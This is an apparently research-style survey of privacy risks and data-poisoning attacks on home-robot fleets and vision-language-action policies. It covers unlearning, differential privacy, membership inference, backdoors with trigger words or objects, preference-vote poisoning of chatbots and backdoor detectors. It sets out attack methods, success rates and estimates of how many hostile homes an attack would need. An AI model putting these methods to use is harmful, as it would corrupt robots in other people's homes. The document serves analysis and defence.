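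*Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the similarity between consecutive camera frames. From eight updates in a row, it rebuilt small images of simulated rooms it had not trained on, with a typical error of about 12% of the full brightness range. It also identified all of the robot's movements. The attacker saw a separate update for every moment, whereas FedVLA's robots send updated parameters, which may mix many moments together. Even so, the maker might still learn something about what a home looks like if video never leaves it.

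### Retraining without the household's data

The most reliable way to remove a household's direct influence is to retrain the policy without its episodes. The maker has to go back to a version from before the household's first episode and repeat all the later training. Fine-tuning OpenVLA on roughly 200 demonstrations took Peng and colleagues 17 to 28 hours on four data-centre processors. The model's original training used 970,000 demonstrations.

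Retraining costs about the same whether one household leaves or a thousand do, so a maker could collect deletion requests and carry them out together the next time it trained a policy from scratch. Until then, robots in other homes would keep running a policy influenced by the deleted episodes. Those episodes might even influence the new policy indirectly, because recordings from other homes would include actions chosen by the old policy.

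### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning adjusts an existing model so that it behaves as though it had never trained on certain data. *VLA-Forget*, by Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), starts with a set of examples to forget and another to retain. It then adjusts selected parts of the model to minimise

*L*(retain) + *λ*₁*L*(features) − *λ*₂*L*(forget) − *λ*₃*L*(mismatch).

The first term is the error on the examples to keep, and the second measures unwanted changes in how the model represents images. The minus signs reward the model for making more errors on the examples to forget and for moving away from its old responses to them. The three *λ* values balance these aims.

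On OpenVLA, VLA-Forget scored 93 for forgetting and left the robot with a 78% success rate. A cruder method that only increased the error on the unwanted examples also scored 93, but left the robot with a 40% success rate. Even VLA-Forget reduced accuracy on the retained actions by 0.21, compared with 0.88 on the forgotten ones. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware partly reversed the forgetting, and the forgetting score fell from 93 to 88 at the strongest compression tested.

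Ranjan and Polyzou set out to remove behaviours, such as grasping the red cup when asked for the blue one. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also applies unlearning to a fault in behaviour. Removing a household's data is a different problem, because most of its episodes teach the same skills as other households' episodes. A policy retrained without the Berlin dinner could still take a plate, and should do about as well on that recording as on one from any unfamiliar home. If unlearning made the policy unusually bad at that dinner, it would have removed too much, and the unusual errors might reveal which household had asked for deletion.

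Ranjan and Polyzou say their method does not certify that anything has been erased, and warn that repeated erasure requests could gradually degrade the robot's performance. A fleet of home robots would receive such requests regularly.

### Differential privacy for a whole household

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one contributor during training, so the maker has to adopt it before it trains on the data. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give the standard definition. A randomised training method *A* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if

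Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

for every set of possible results *S* and every pair of datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one contributor. Small values of *ε* and *δ* mean that the trained policy would be almost as likely to turn out the same way without that contributor.

This also limits membership inference. If *S* is the set of policies that a test flags as trained on the data in question, then by the formula the test's detection rate can be at most *e*^*ε* times its false-alarm rate, plus *δ*. With *ε* = 1 and a negligible *δ*, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate could detect at most about 2.7% of contributors. On OpenVLA, which had no such protection, Peng and colleagues' action-error test detected 70% of individual training moments at the same false-alarm rate.

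The guarantee depends on what counts as one contributor. *PrivORL* (2025), a method for protecting reinforcement learning data, can protect either a single step or a whole trajectory. Neither is enough for a home, because if the maker removed one episode, dozens of others could still show the same kitchen and the same child. If a method guarantees *ε* for one episode, the simplest bound for a household with *k* episodes is *kε*. If *ε* is 0.1 and a household contributes one episode a week for a year, the bound is 5.2, and the permitted ratio of probabilities rises from about 1.1 to 181. Tighter calculations exist for some training methods, but households that contribute more still get weaker protection.

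Chua and colleagues also describe a method that protects each user as a unit. If each household were a unit, each training step would select a group of households and, for each one, average the changes suggested by its episodes. It would then shrink any household's average that exceeded a fixed size, combine the averages and add random noise. This would protect a partner or child who lives in the home, but a cleaner who works in ten homes would appear in ten units and be less protected than the families.

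The noise makes the model worse. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on emails from about 18,000 senders, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 19.5 without privacy protection. With up to ten emails from each sender, it rose to 28.5 at *ε* = 8 and 35.2 at *ε* = 1. Tau's pilot has room for at most 1,000 households, and the same amount of noise worsens a model more when there are fewer households to average over.

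Privacy losses add up when a policy is retrained repeatedly on the same household's data, and *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains how they combine. By simple addition, 12 monthly updates that each used the household's data at *ε* = 1 would give a total *ε* of 12. Compressing the finished policy cannot weaken the differential privacy guarantee, which is an advantage over approximate unlearning.

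No published test seems to have measured how well a VLA performs after training with household-level differential privacy. Bhujel and colleagues found that a form of differential privacy was the strongest defence against their attack, but did not measure its effect on navigation. Gong and colleagues identified only two kinds of model-level privacy protection in their review, federated learning and key-based personalisation.

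### Membership inference as an audit tool

People who suspect that a maker trained a policy on data from their home could in principle check with membership inference, which Peng and colleagues suggest using to detect unauthorised training data. But they would need the recordings from their home, which the maker normally holds, and a way to run them through the right version of the policy. In Europe people can request a copy of their data, but this does not give them access to the model.

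*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that they could not prove their case this way even with both. A convincing test needs a known false-alarm rate, which depends on how the policy would have responded without the household's data. An outsider cannot retrain the policy to find out. Comparing the disputed recording with later ones does not solve this, since the furniture, the robot and the tasks may all have changed.

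*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership tests often mistake records that closely resemble training data for the training data itself. This matters less to someone who asks whether a maker ever used data from their home. But if a family agreed to training until May and then opted out, a recording from June might test positive because the policy was legitimately trained on April recordings of the same kitchen.

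One sound alternative is to plant a random marker in advance. A household could choose one of 1,000 printed patterns at random and put it on the fridge. Later, it would test the policy on versions of the recording that differed only in the pattern. If the policy had never trained on the home, the chosen pattern would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. But a policy learns to predict movements and might ignore a pattern unrelated to them, so a failed test would not show that the maker hadn't used the recording. Nobody appears to have tried this on a robot policy.

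A regulator could do better by inspecting the maker's records of which episodes went into each version. It could also have the maker leave a random selection of consenting households out of training, then run the test on their recordings to measure its false-alarm rate. Without such cooperation, a positive result is a good reason to demand the records but weak evidence that the maker broke its promise. A negative result is even weaker evidence that the maker kept it, since a maker can hide the signal without removing any data. When Peng and colleagues added randomness inside OpenVLA as it ran, the AUC of the single-moment test fell from about 0.92 to 0.72, while the robot still succeeded in 67% of its tasks.

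## How a hostile household could corrupt the training data

A hostile household could use its recordings to corrupt the shared policy through data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training data to make the trained model misbehave.

No public report seems to describe a household corrupting the training data of a fleet of robots. The evidence comes from mathematical studies of much simpler learning programs and from experiments on language models, whose makers also retrain them on what users do.

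### What the attacker controls

An attacker with an ordinary account and an unmodified robot can influence the training data in the same ways as any other household, through the scene, the instruction, the outcome label and perhaps corrections. Someone with more money could do this from several accounts.

The attacker has no access to the training code and cannot choose which episodes pass the maker's filters or how often the learner samples them. In most episodes the policy or a remote operator, not the attacker, chooses the robot's movements. Someone who broke into the maker's servers could change all of this without having to stage anything in a home.

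*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes a stronger attacker than a household, a supplier of recordings of remotely operated robots. The supplier controls the robot's movements, which a household normally does not. But the recordings have to look safe and well made, and the supplier does not control the instructions or rewards that others use in later training.

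The difficulty of an attack also depends on the type of service. If a Tau customer staged something odd, the remote operator would see it. A NEO working alone would give an attacker more privacy, but the attacker would have to pay for each extra robot.

A household can see how its robot behaves, but not the policy's weights or the data from other homes. Much of the theory assumes a better-informed attacker. Kloft and Laskov (2010) justify this assumption in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* with the cryptographic principle that a security measure should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Results based on this assumption are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of what a typical hostile household would achieve.

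### Sabotage, backdoors, bias and pranks

Attackers could want quite different things from the shared policy:

| Aim | Effect in other homes | Plausible motive | Would ordinary episodes counteract it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage | The robot gets worse at a common chore | A rival wants to damage the product, or a cleaner has lost work to it | Yes, because most homes provide good examples of the chore |
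| Backdoor | The robot works normally until it meets a chosen object or phrase, the trigger, and then misbehaves | Extorting money from the maker, or harming a particular person | Very little, if the trigger is rare elsewhere |
| Bias | The robot favours one brand of detergent or one way of folding towels | Profit, or a wish to have things done a certain way | Partly, if other homes make different choices |
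| Prank | The robot makes a rude gesture when a certain song plays | Amusement and attention | That depends on how common the song is |

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) gives industrial sabotage and profit as motives for poisoning data. Its example of profit is an attacker who makes a trained system recommend the attacker's own products.

A backdoor is probably the hardest of these for a maker to notice, because the policy passes any test that does not include the trigger. Deliberate bias is hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because a family that always wants its towels folded in thirds sends the same recordings whether or not it hopes to change how robots fold towels in other homes.

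Pranks might attract the most participants, though they look the least serious. A prankster with a large online following could recruit people who already own the robot, while a saboteur would probably have to pay for every account.

### What changes when the policy keeps learning

When a maker retrains a policy regularly, an attacker's own robot receives each new version, so the attacker can check whether the last attempt had any effect and then change the next batch of episodes. If the maker trained the policy only once, the attacker would have one chance and would have to guess what would work.

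How easily a saboteur could tell whether an attack had worked depends on the attack's aim. Suppose a robot normally succeeds at a chore 90% of the time, and the saboteur's episodes lower this to 88%. In 50 attempts, chance alone typically moves the observed success rate by about four percentage points, so the saboteur could not detect the drop. A backdoor would be much easier to check, because the robot would do something obviously strange when it met the trigger.

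Retraining also gives the maker repeated chances to notice a problem and remove the data responsible. Even if nobody notices, later episodes from other homes may weaken the planted behaviour, and the attacker would then have to keep sending poisoned episodes to maintain it.

### How honest data limits an attack

Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an attacker can push one very simple program that keeps learning. It does anomaly detection, which means learning what normal data look like and flagging anything unusual. The program stores the average of *n* data points, called the centre *c*, and accepts a new point *x* as normal if it lies within a distance *r*:

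‖*x* − *c*‖ ≤ *r*.

Each accepted point then changes the average. The attacker knows the program and its training data but can only add points. They want the program to accept something it would at first have flagged. Their best strategy is to add points that the program only just accepts, all on the same side of the average, so the average gradually moves that way.

Let *Dᵢ* be the distance that the centre has moved after *i* poisoned points, measured in units of *r*. If the program remembers every point it has ever received, then

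*Dᵢ* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

If it keeps a fixed number of points and drops an old one for each new one, the distance grows much faster. When the program removes old points at random, the expected distance is

*Dᵢ* = *i*/*n*.

To move the centre by three units, the attacker needs at least 19 times as many points as the program started with if the program keeps every point, but only three times as many if it keeps only a fixed number. Keeping old points longer therefore makes the program safer but slower to adjust when the world really changes. Makers of home robots face a similar choice when they decide how long to keep old episodes in the training mix.

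These formulas assume that every new point comes from the attacker. Kloft and Laskov also considered an attacker who supplies only a share *ν* of the new points. In the fixed-memory program, each poisoned point moves the centre by *r*/*n*, while an honest point moves it back, on average, by *D* times that amount. The two effects balance when *ν* = (1 − *ν*)*D*, so the expected distance never exceeds

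*ν*/(1 − *ν*).

An attacker who supplies 1% of the data can move the centre by only about 1% of *r*, however long the attack lasts, but one who supplies half the data can move it by *r*.

This result assumes that the program keeps accepting all honest points as its centre moves. Kloft and Laskov then dropped that assumption and had the program reset itself if it rejected more than a set fraction of honest points. If that fraction and the attacker's share are both 1%, the limit is about 2% of *r*.

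The attack was also tested on recorded web traffic, with a program that replaced the most similar old point whenever a new one arrived. An attacker who controlled all the incoming data needed at most 35% as many points as the program had started with. The protection therefore comes from limiting the attacker's share of the incoming data.

This theory is about a single average, which does not describe a robot policy well because the policy has to respond differently to different scenes. One household in 10,000 would supply about 0.01% of a fleet's episodes, and other homes' honest episodes of loading a dishwasher would counteract its bad ones. But if the household's episodes all contained an object that no other home had, there might be almost no honest data about how to behave around it. The attacker's share of the data for that kind of scene would be close to 100%, and *ν*/(1 − *ν*) would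 set no useful limit.

### Timing and planning

Wang and Chaudhuri studied a linear classifier, a program that sorts examples into two classes by adding up weighted features. The classifier adjusts its weights after every example. They assumed an attacker who knows the whole sequence of training data in advance and can alter at most *K* examples.

Each sequence in the experiments had 400 examples, drawn from handwritten digits, pictures of shoes, spam or an artificial dataset. On all but the artificial data, attacks that took account of the order of the examples did more damage than attacks that ignored it. They also did more damage than reversing the labels on *K* examples, the nearest equivalent to a household that taps "failed" after every success.

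The best time to attack depended on how much the classifier changed with each update. If its updates stayed large and the attacker cared only about the final version, late examples were the most useful. If the updates shrank quickly, early examples had the most influence, and the classifier was easier to corrupt. Wang and Chaudhuri recommended methods that prevent a few examples from dominating any one version, and *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) later analysed when defences against such attacks succeed.

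A household would find it hard to exploit the order in which a policy trains on episodes. In the AGIBOT systems, the learner samples from stores of old and new episodes, so the time a household sends an episode only partly determines when the policy trains on it. An attacker may also want every released version of a fleet's policy to misbehave, and in these experiments that was harder than corrupting only the last version.

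Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed the assumption that the attacker knows the future. They treated poisoning as a control problem, like steering a vehicle. At each step *t* the attacker sees the current model *θₜ* and the next data point *zₜ*, replaces that point with *aₜ*, and the model updates to

*θₜ₊₁* = *f*(*θₜ*, *aₜ*).

The attacker wants to minimise the expected total of

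*γᵗ* · [*λm*(*θₜ*) + *e*(*zₜ*, *aₜ*)]

over all steps. The term *m* is small when the model behaves as the attacker wishes, and *e* is the cost of altering the data. The weight *λ* balances the two, and *γ* makes later costs count for less. This attacker knows the update rule *f* but has to estimate what future data will look like from what has already arrived.

Their central result limits how much this ignorance costs. If the estimated distribution of the data differs from the true one by *ε*, the attacker's total cost exceeds the best possible by at most

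*γC*·*ε*/(1 − *γ*)²,

where *C* is the largest possible cost of a single step. For data drawn from a fixed, finite set, the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* observations, so four times as many observations halve it.

That limit is very loose. At *γ* = 0.99, the value used in the experiments, it is informative only if *ε* is below about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 2. The experiments are stronger evidence. In one artificial test, the attacker's total score, where lower is better for the attacker, was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with an attack planned only one step ahead. An attack planned further ahead reduced it to 1,265, almost as low as the 1,256 of an attacker who knew all the future data. This attack made large changes early and then small ones to hold the model in place. Planning ahead also matched the all-knowing attacker on the seven real datasets where it was possible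 to plan 80 steps ahead.

So not knowing what other homes will send is a weak protection against an attacker who can plan. But the attacker in this study could alter every data point and see the model's exact parameters after each update. A household would control a tiny fraction of the data and see only its own robot's behaviour, perhaps once a month. The study does not show that anyone could steer a large policy with such limited control and information.

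### Chatbots that learned from their users

The best-known case of users corrupting a product that learned from them is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours it was posting offensive messages. According to PCWorld, Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not this one.

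Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then added the phrases to its vocabulary. But Tay could have repeated a phrase on request without learning it, so it is unclear how much of its behaviour came from poisoned data. Tay is better evidence of strangers' willingness to join in making a new product misbehave than of how they could change a trained model.

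Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested that more directly in *LLM Hypnosis*. Chatbot makers often collect upvotes and downvotes to retrain the model that all users share. The attacker in this study is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote on the model's answers but cannot write the answers. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears.

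The researchers simulated such votes and used them to train open models with 7 billion parameters. In one test, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples to promote a false claim about an invented animal called a "wag". The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a maker who checked only that score would have missed the poisoning.

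The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most clean feedback concerns other subjects and does not counteract them.

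The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer factual questions in its own words. With up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000, it reverted to what it had learned before. With 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of open-ended answers after the standard 200 poisoned examples. The researchers think it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. They did not test commercial chatbots, whose makers might filter the votes.

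A theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), found that an attacker may need to add many poisoned preferences to corrupt a model trained on a fixed preference dataset.

A robot owner's "done" button works much like an upvote, so a household could wait for the robot to do something badly and then press the button to report success. By analogy with the insecure code, a household might find it easier to make the robot rougher with glasses than to teach it a new skill.

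Collecting the episodes would be slow, though. A chatbot user who gets the false answer half the time needs about 200 tries to get it 100 times. If a robot mishandled a glass in 2% of attempts, the household would need about 5,000 attempts to collect 100 such episodes. Giving deliberately bad corrections could be quicker, if the maker trained on customers' corrections.

### A fixed share or a fixed number of episodes

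If a fleet in 10,000 homes sent 50 episodes per home in each retraining round, the maker would receive 500,000 episodes. An attacker who needed to poison 1% of them would have to supply 5,000 episodes, which would take 100 homes. At NEO's rental price of $499 a month, 100 robots would cost about $50,000 a month.

The 1% is only an example, and the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

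The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

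If 250 poisoned episodes were also enough for a robot policy, five homes could supply them in one round, for about $2,500 a month. The gap between the two rules grows with the fleet:

| Homes in the fleet | Episodes per round | Hostile homes needed for a 1% share | Hostile homes needed for 250 episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 25,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 5 |
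| 100,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

A fleet becomes safer as it grows if the success of an attack depends on the share of training episodes that are poisoned, but growth gives no protection if success depends on the number. A larger fleet is also probably more likely to include at least five hostile owners. A single home could supply 250 episodes over five rounds if the maker kept them all in the training data, though its share would stay at 0.01%.

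Both rules may be right for different attacks. In Kloft and Laskov's program, every honest data point counteracts the poisoned ones, so the attacker's share of the data limits the attack. In the language models, hardly any clean text contained the trigger, so adding more clean text did little to counteract the planted behaviour. If robot policies work in the same way, sabotaging a common chore would require poisoning a large share of the episodes, while planting a backdoor might require only a fixed number. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) also finds that the effect of poisoning grows at different rates under different conditions. Its mathematical model divides what a system learns into many parts. Under some conditions most parts receive no poisoned examples, while under others every part receives many examples, both clean and poisoned.

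The figure of 250 may not apply to robots, for several reasons. Souly and colleagues' attacker could write each document freely, while a household would have to produce its examples with a real robot and get them past the maker's filters. The planted behaviours were also simple, and more complicated ones might need more examples. Further training on clean data slowly weakened one of the backdoors, and a home fleet would supply such data in every round. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into a finished product.

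It isn't clear what would count as one sample of robot data. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a ten-minute robot episode can contain 120,000 actions. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A long episode split into many training samples could contribute to many updates, so fewer than 250 episodes might be enough to poison the policy. But those samples would all show the same few minutes in one kitchen, so they might teach the policy much less than the same number of separate episodes.

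No one has shown which rule holds for large robot policies. Published tests on robots mostly use small datasets. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a 1% poisoning rate meant five of 500 demonstrations, and *State Backdoor* (2026) used a 10% rate with 100 recordings per task. An attack that succeeds at a single dataset size is consistent with either rule.

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) planted a backdoor with three poisoned episodes among 320 clean ones, a rate of about 1%. At the same rate, an attacker would need about 230 episodes to poison a volunteer-contributed public collection of 22,900. If only the number mattered, three might still be enough, and Bühler and Schutera call this an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned episodes fixed while adding far more clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text. Even that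 public collection is less than 5% of what the imaginary fleet would send in a single round.

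## Poisoning experiments on robot policies

Since 2025, researchers have planted backdoors in several openly available VLAs, using simulators and small robot arms in laboratories. No published experiment seems to have used a fleet of home robots. The researchers could also do things that a customer normally cannot, such as choosing the robot's movements in the poisoned recordings.

These studies define a successful attack in two ways. In some, the attack succeeds if the robot fails at its job when the trigger is present. In others, the robot must complete a different job that the attacker chose, which is much harder to achieve.

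### A trigger word

In July 2026, Bühler and Schutera published a test on SmolVLA, an open model with about 450 million parameters, and a low-cost SO-101 arm. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. The attacker in this study contributes recordings to a public dataset and can edit them first, but has no control over training. Each poisoned episode paired a nonsense word in the instruction with one fixed arm position. Bühler and Schutera trained three versions of the policy on 320 clean episodes and different numbers of poisoned ones:

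| Poisoned episodes | Success without the word (30 trials) | Success with the word (90 trials) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With one poisoned episode, the policy still moved the arm plausibly, but no longer precisely enough to finish the job. With three, the arm went to the fixed position and stayed there. The word worked anywhere in the sentence, although it appeared only at the start in the poisoned episodes.

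The first row weakens the result for a single episode. An unfamiliar word nearly halved the success rate of an unpoisoned policy, so the fair comparison is between 27.8% (25 successes in 90 trials) and 6.7% (6 in 90). The 30 trials without the word are also too few to show that the poisoning did not harm normal performance, since chance alone typically moves such a result by about nine percentage points.

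The study covers one task, one robot arm and one trigger word. People phrase requests in many ways at home, so a policy trained on home data would probably be better at ignoring odd words than the one in the study.

### The arm's starting position

*State Backdoor* also assumes that the attacker can alter training data but knows nothing about the model. The trigger is a slightly unusual starting position of the arm. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data for five tasks on a physical SO-101 arm, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button, and trained five models on each task. The robot failed in 90% to 98% of trials with the trigger and succeeded in 79% to 97% without it, at most four points below the same models trained on unpoisoned data. Any failure counts as a success for the attacker, so an unpoisoned policy that succeeds 80% of the time would already give a 20% attack success rate.

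Two older attacks with visual triggers did worse on the physical arm but about as well in simulation. The paper attributes this to changes in lighting and viewpoint, which make a visual trigger unreliable in a real room but don't affect the arm's own position readings.

To trigger this backdoor, someone has to put the victim's robot in the chosen starting position. In the paper's scenario, a maintenance technician does this. A customer who had poisoned the data could not do it in a stranger's home, and would have to hope that other robots started in that position by chance.

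The researchers tried three defences: removing some of the model's neurons, compressing the camera images, and steering the model's visual attention towards meaningful parts of the scene. The attack still worked at least 86% of the time. Two of these defences work on images, so they were unlikely to stop a trigger that isn't in the image. Moving every robot to a standard position before each task might work better, but the paper does not test this.

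A dataset's owner can use the same effect benignly, by planting such a response and later checking whether someone else's model has it. In tests on five datasets, the owner's secret starting position produced the strongest response 97.3% of the time. Unlike a household that puts a random pattern on its fridge, the dataset owner also alters the recorded movements, so learning the marker helps the policy predict them.

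### Steering a robot to a different task

Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, tried to make a robot perform an action of the attacker's choice instead of its assigned task. Their attack, GoBA, works only through the training data. Human operators recorded demonstrations in LIBERO, the simulated tasks described earlier, in which the arm ignored its instruction, picked up a box with a toxic-material label and put it on the right side of the table. These made up 10% of the demonstrations, or about 56 for every 500 clean ones.

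When the box was in view, a model called π0 completed the attacker's task in 97.0% of trials and OpenVLA in 58.4%. Both models worked normally when it was absent. In roughly a third or more of its trials with the box in view, OpenVLA went for the box but failed to pick it up or put it in the right place, since a backdoor can redirect a robot's existing skills but can't add new ones.

These results depended heavily on the amount of poisoned data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, from November 2026, reruns GoBA at a 1% poisoning rate. The attacker's task succeeded in 13.3% of trials on π0 and 7.7% on OpenVLA. The trigger objects and target tasks differed from those in the original study, so the size of the drop is only approximate. The share and the number of poisoned demonstrations fell together, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

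The same paper tests BackdoorVLA, an attack that *AttackVLA* (2025) had found highly successful in simulation and on a physical arm. Across four models, GoBA and BackdoorVLA had average success rates between 8% and 18% at the 1% poisoning rate. The robot nearly always approached the trigger object but usually failed to carry it through the remaining steps. It still failed at its original task in 70% to 94% of trials, depending on the attack and the model.

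The paper's own attack had a success rate of 86.4% on one group of LIBERO tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA. It averaged 78.2% across four models and four groups of tasks. The poisoned model's normal success rate on the first group was 95.2%, compared with a published 97.6% for a clean model. But this attacker has full access to the model, so they can tune the trigger object against the model's weights and change the training procedure.

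The change in training addresses a conflict between the two kinds of data. Clean demonstrations teach the robot to follow the instruction, while poisoned ones teach it to ignore the instruction when the trigger is there. In conventional training, the adjustments suggested by the two conflicted 68% of the time, and the attacker's procedure reduced this to 38%. The researchers also removed each advantage in turn:

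| Trigger | Training | Attacker's task completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuned to the model | Attacker's procedure | 86.4% |
| Tuned to the model | Conventional | 68.8% |
| Not tuned | Attacker's procedure | 20.4% |

Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), in *ATAAT*, likewise say older attacks failed because of conflicting updates. They report more than 80% targeted success at a 5% poisoning rate and say that a version of their method works through data poisoning.

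*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also includes a physical test, which used 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the robot arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed at its intended task in 72. Even without the trigger, it failed in 32 of 80 trials.

A customer has neither of this attacker's advantages and can only contribute data, so their success rate would be closer to the 8% to 18% of the older attacks than to 86.4%. Even those older attacks rely on demonstrations of the robot doing the wrong thing, which a customer could not easily produce. If the maker builds on a public model, outsiders can tune a trigger against that model, but the trigger might not still work after the maker's own training. A customer who only wants other robots to fail has better odds, judging by the 70% to 94% disruption.

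### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how well backdoors survive further training on clean data. They assumed an attacker who controls a public base model before anyone downloads it. They planted backdoors in OpenVLA, fine-tuned it on clean LIBERO data as a user would, and then showed it the trigger.

After ordinary data poisoning, the robot succeeded in 79% to 92% of triggered trials, so the clean training had removed most of the backdoor. With the method from *BadVLA* (2025), an early attack that requires control over training and only makes the robot fail, it succeeded in 54% to 68%. With INFUSE, the researchers' own attack, it succeeded in at most 5.4%, and its normal performance stayed close to that of a clean model. On a physical arm, INFUSE cut average success from 28% to about 5%.

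INFUSE's backdoor survives fine-tuning because it is in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes. The parts that interpret images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that changed most, such as the one that produces movement. Learning While Deploying freezes the parts that interpret images and language, so if its maker had started from a poisoned base model, fleet training would probably have left the backdoor in place. A household's episodes, by contrast, could change only the part that produces movement. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues put a backdoor in the parts that change most, clean training removed nearly all of it.

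The backdoor in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* was harder to remove than ordinary data poisoning. Another 1,000 steps of clean training reduced the attacker's success rate from 86.4% to 77.4%, and 5,000 steps reduced it to 73.4%. Compressing or blurring the images had a similar effect. The robot's success rate on normal tasks also fell, to 90.2% after the 5,000 steps, so the attack may have succeeded less often partly because the robot performed worse overall.

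Both studies used only clean data for the later training, whereas a fleet's store may still hold the poisoned episodes.

### Backdoors with an off switch

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, studied backdoors that one marker in the instruction activates and another cancels, even with the physical trigger still present. A maker investigating a complaint would see the robot working normally if the test instructions lacked the activating marker.

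The attacker controls only data, but the share is large, at 20% of the demonstrations in two sets of recordings from SO-100 arms. On SmolVLA, the attack worked in 63% to 71% of cases, and the cancelling marker reduced this to zero. With 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, it worked in 43% to 57%. These tests used stored images and counted a case as a success if the policy's first predicted movement was close to the attacker's target, so these figures do not show that a robot would carry out the whole action. On OpenVLA in LIBERO, the attack worked in 24% to 50% of cases. The paper also shows a physical arm misbehaving, but the arm was following a script rather than a poisoned policy.

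One of the detectors tested, an isolation forest, looks for unusual movements. It flagged 1% to 18% of triggered cases from the new attacks, compared with at least 96% of those from State Backdoor. Its settings make it flag about 10% of clean cases too, so it did little better than chance against the new attacks. Two other tests caught the new attacks on SmolVLA. One compares the policy's movements with and without the trigger, and the other checks whether the same triggered input produces the same misbehaviour twice. But both tests require examples of the trigger, and a maker who has those has already largely found the backdoor.

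Syeda and Elmahallawy also reran two older attacks at their original 2% rate, and neither reliably took hold in SmolVLA.

### Detecting a backdoor while the robot works

*TMT* (2026) describes a detector that works without prior knowledge of the trigger. It compares the policy's internal signals with those from trusted runs. One part scores how far the policy's representation of the images and instruction is from normal. The other predicts how that representation should change from one layer of the model to the next and scores the error. The detector raises an alarm if either score is too high.

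The researchers fitted it on three LIBERO tasks and tested it on the other seven:

| Backdoor | Effect on the robot | Triggered runs detected | False alarms on normal runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadVLA | Fails at its task | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | Does the attacker's task | 83.4% | 8.6% |
| DropVLA | Opens its gripper at the wrong time | 73.6% | 0% |

GoBA was hard to detect because each of its movements looked reasonable. The ten other detectors each caught fewer than half of the GoBA runs, and the one that caught the most raised false alarms just as often. In a small test on a physical arm, TMT and a much simpler detector both caught every GoBA run without a false alarm.

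TMT chooses which layers to monitor after it has flagged and confirmed a backdoor on a familiar task, so its results on new tasks depend on that earlier detection. The part of TMT that works without this step caught only 15.2% of the DropVLA runs on new tasks. A maker facing its first attack might therefore do much worse than the table suggests.

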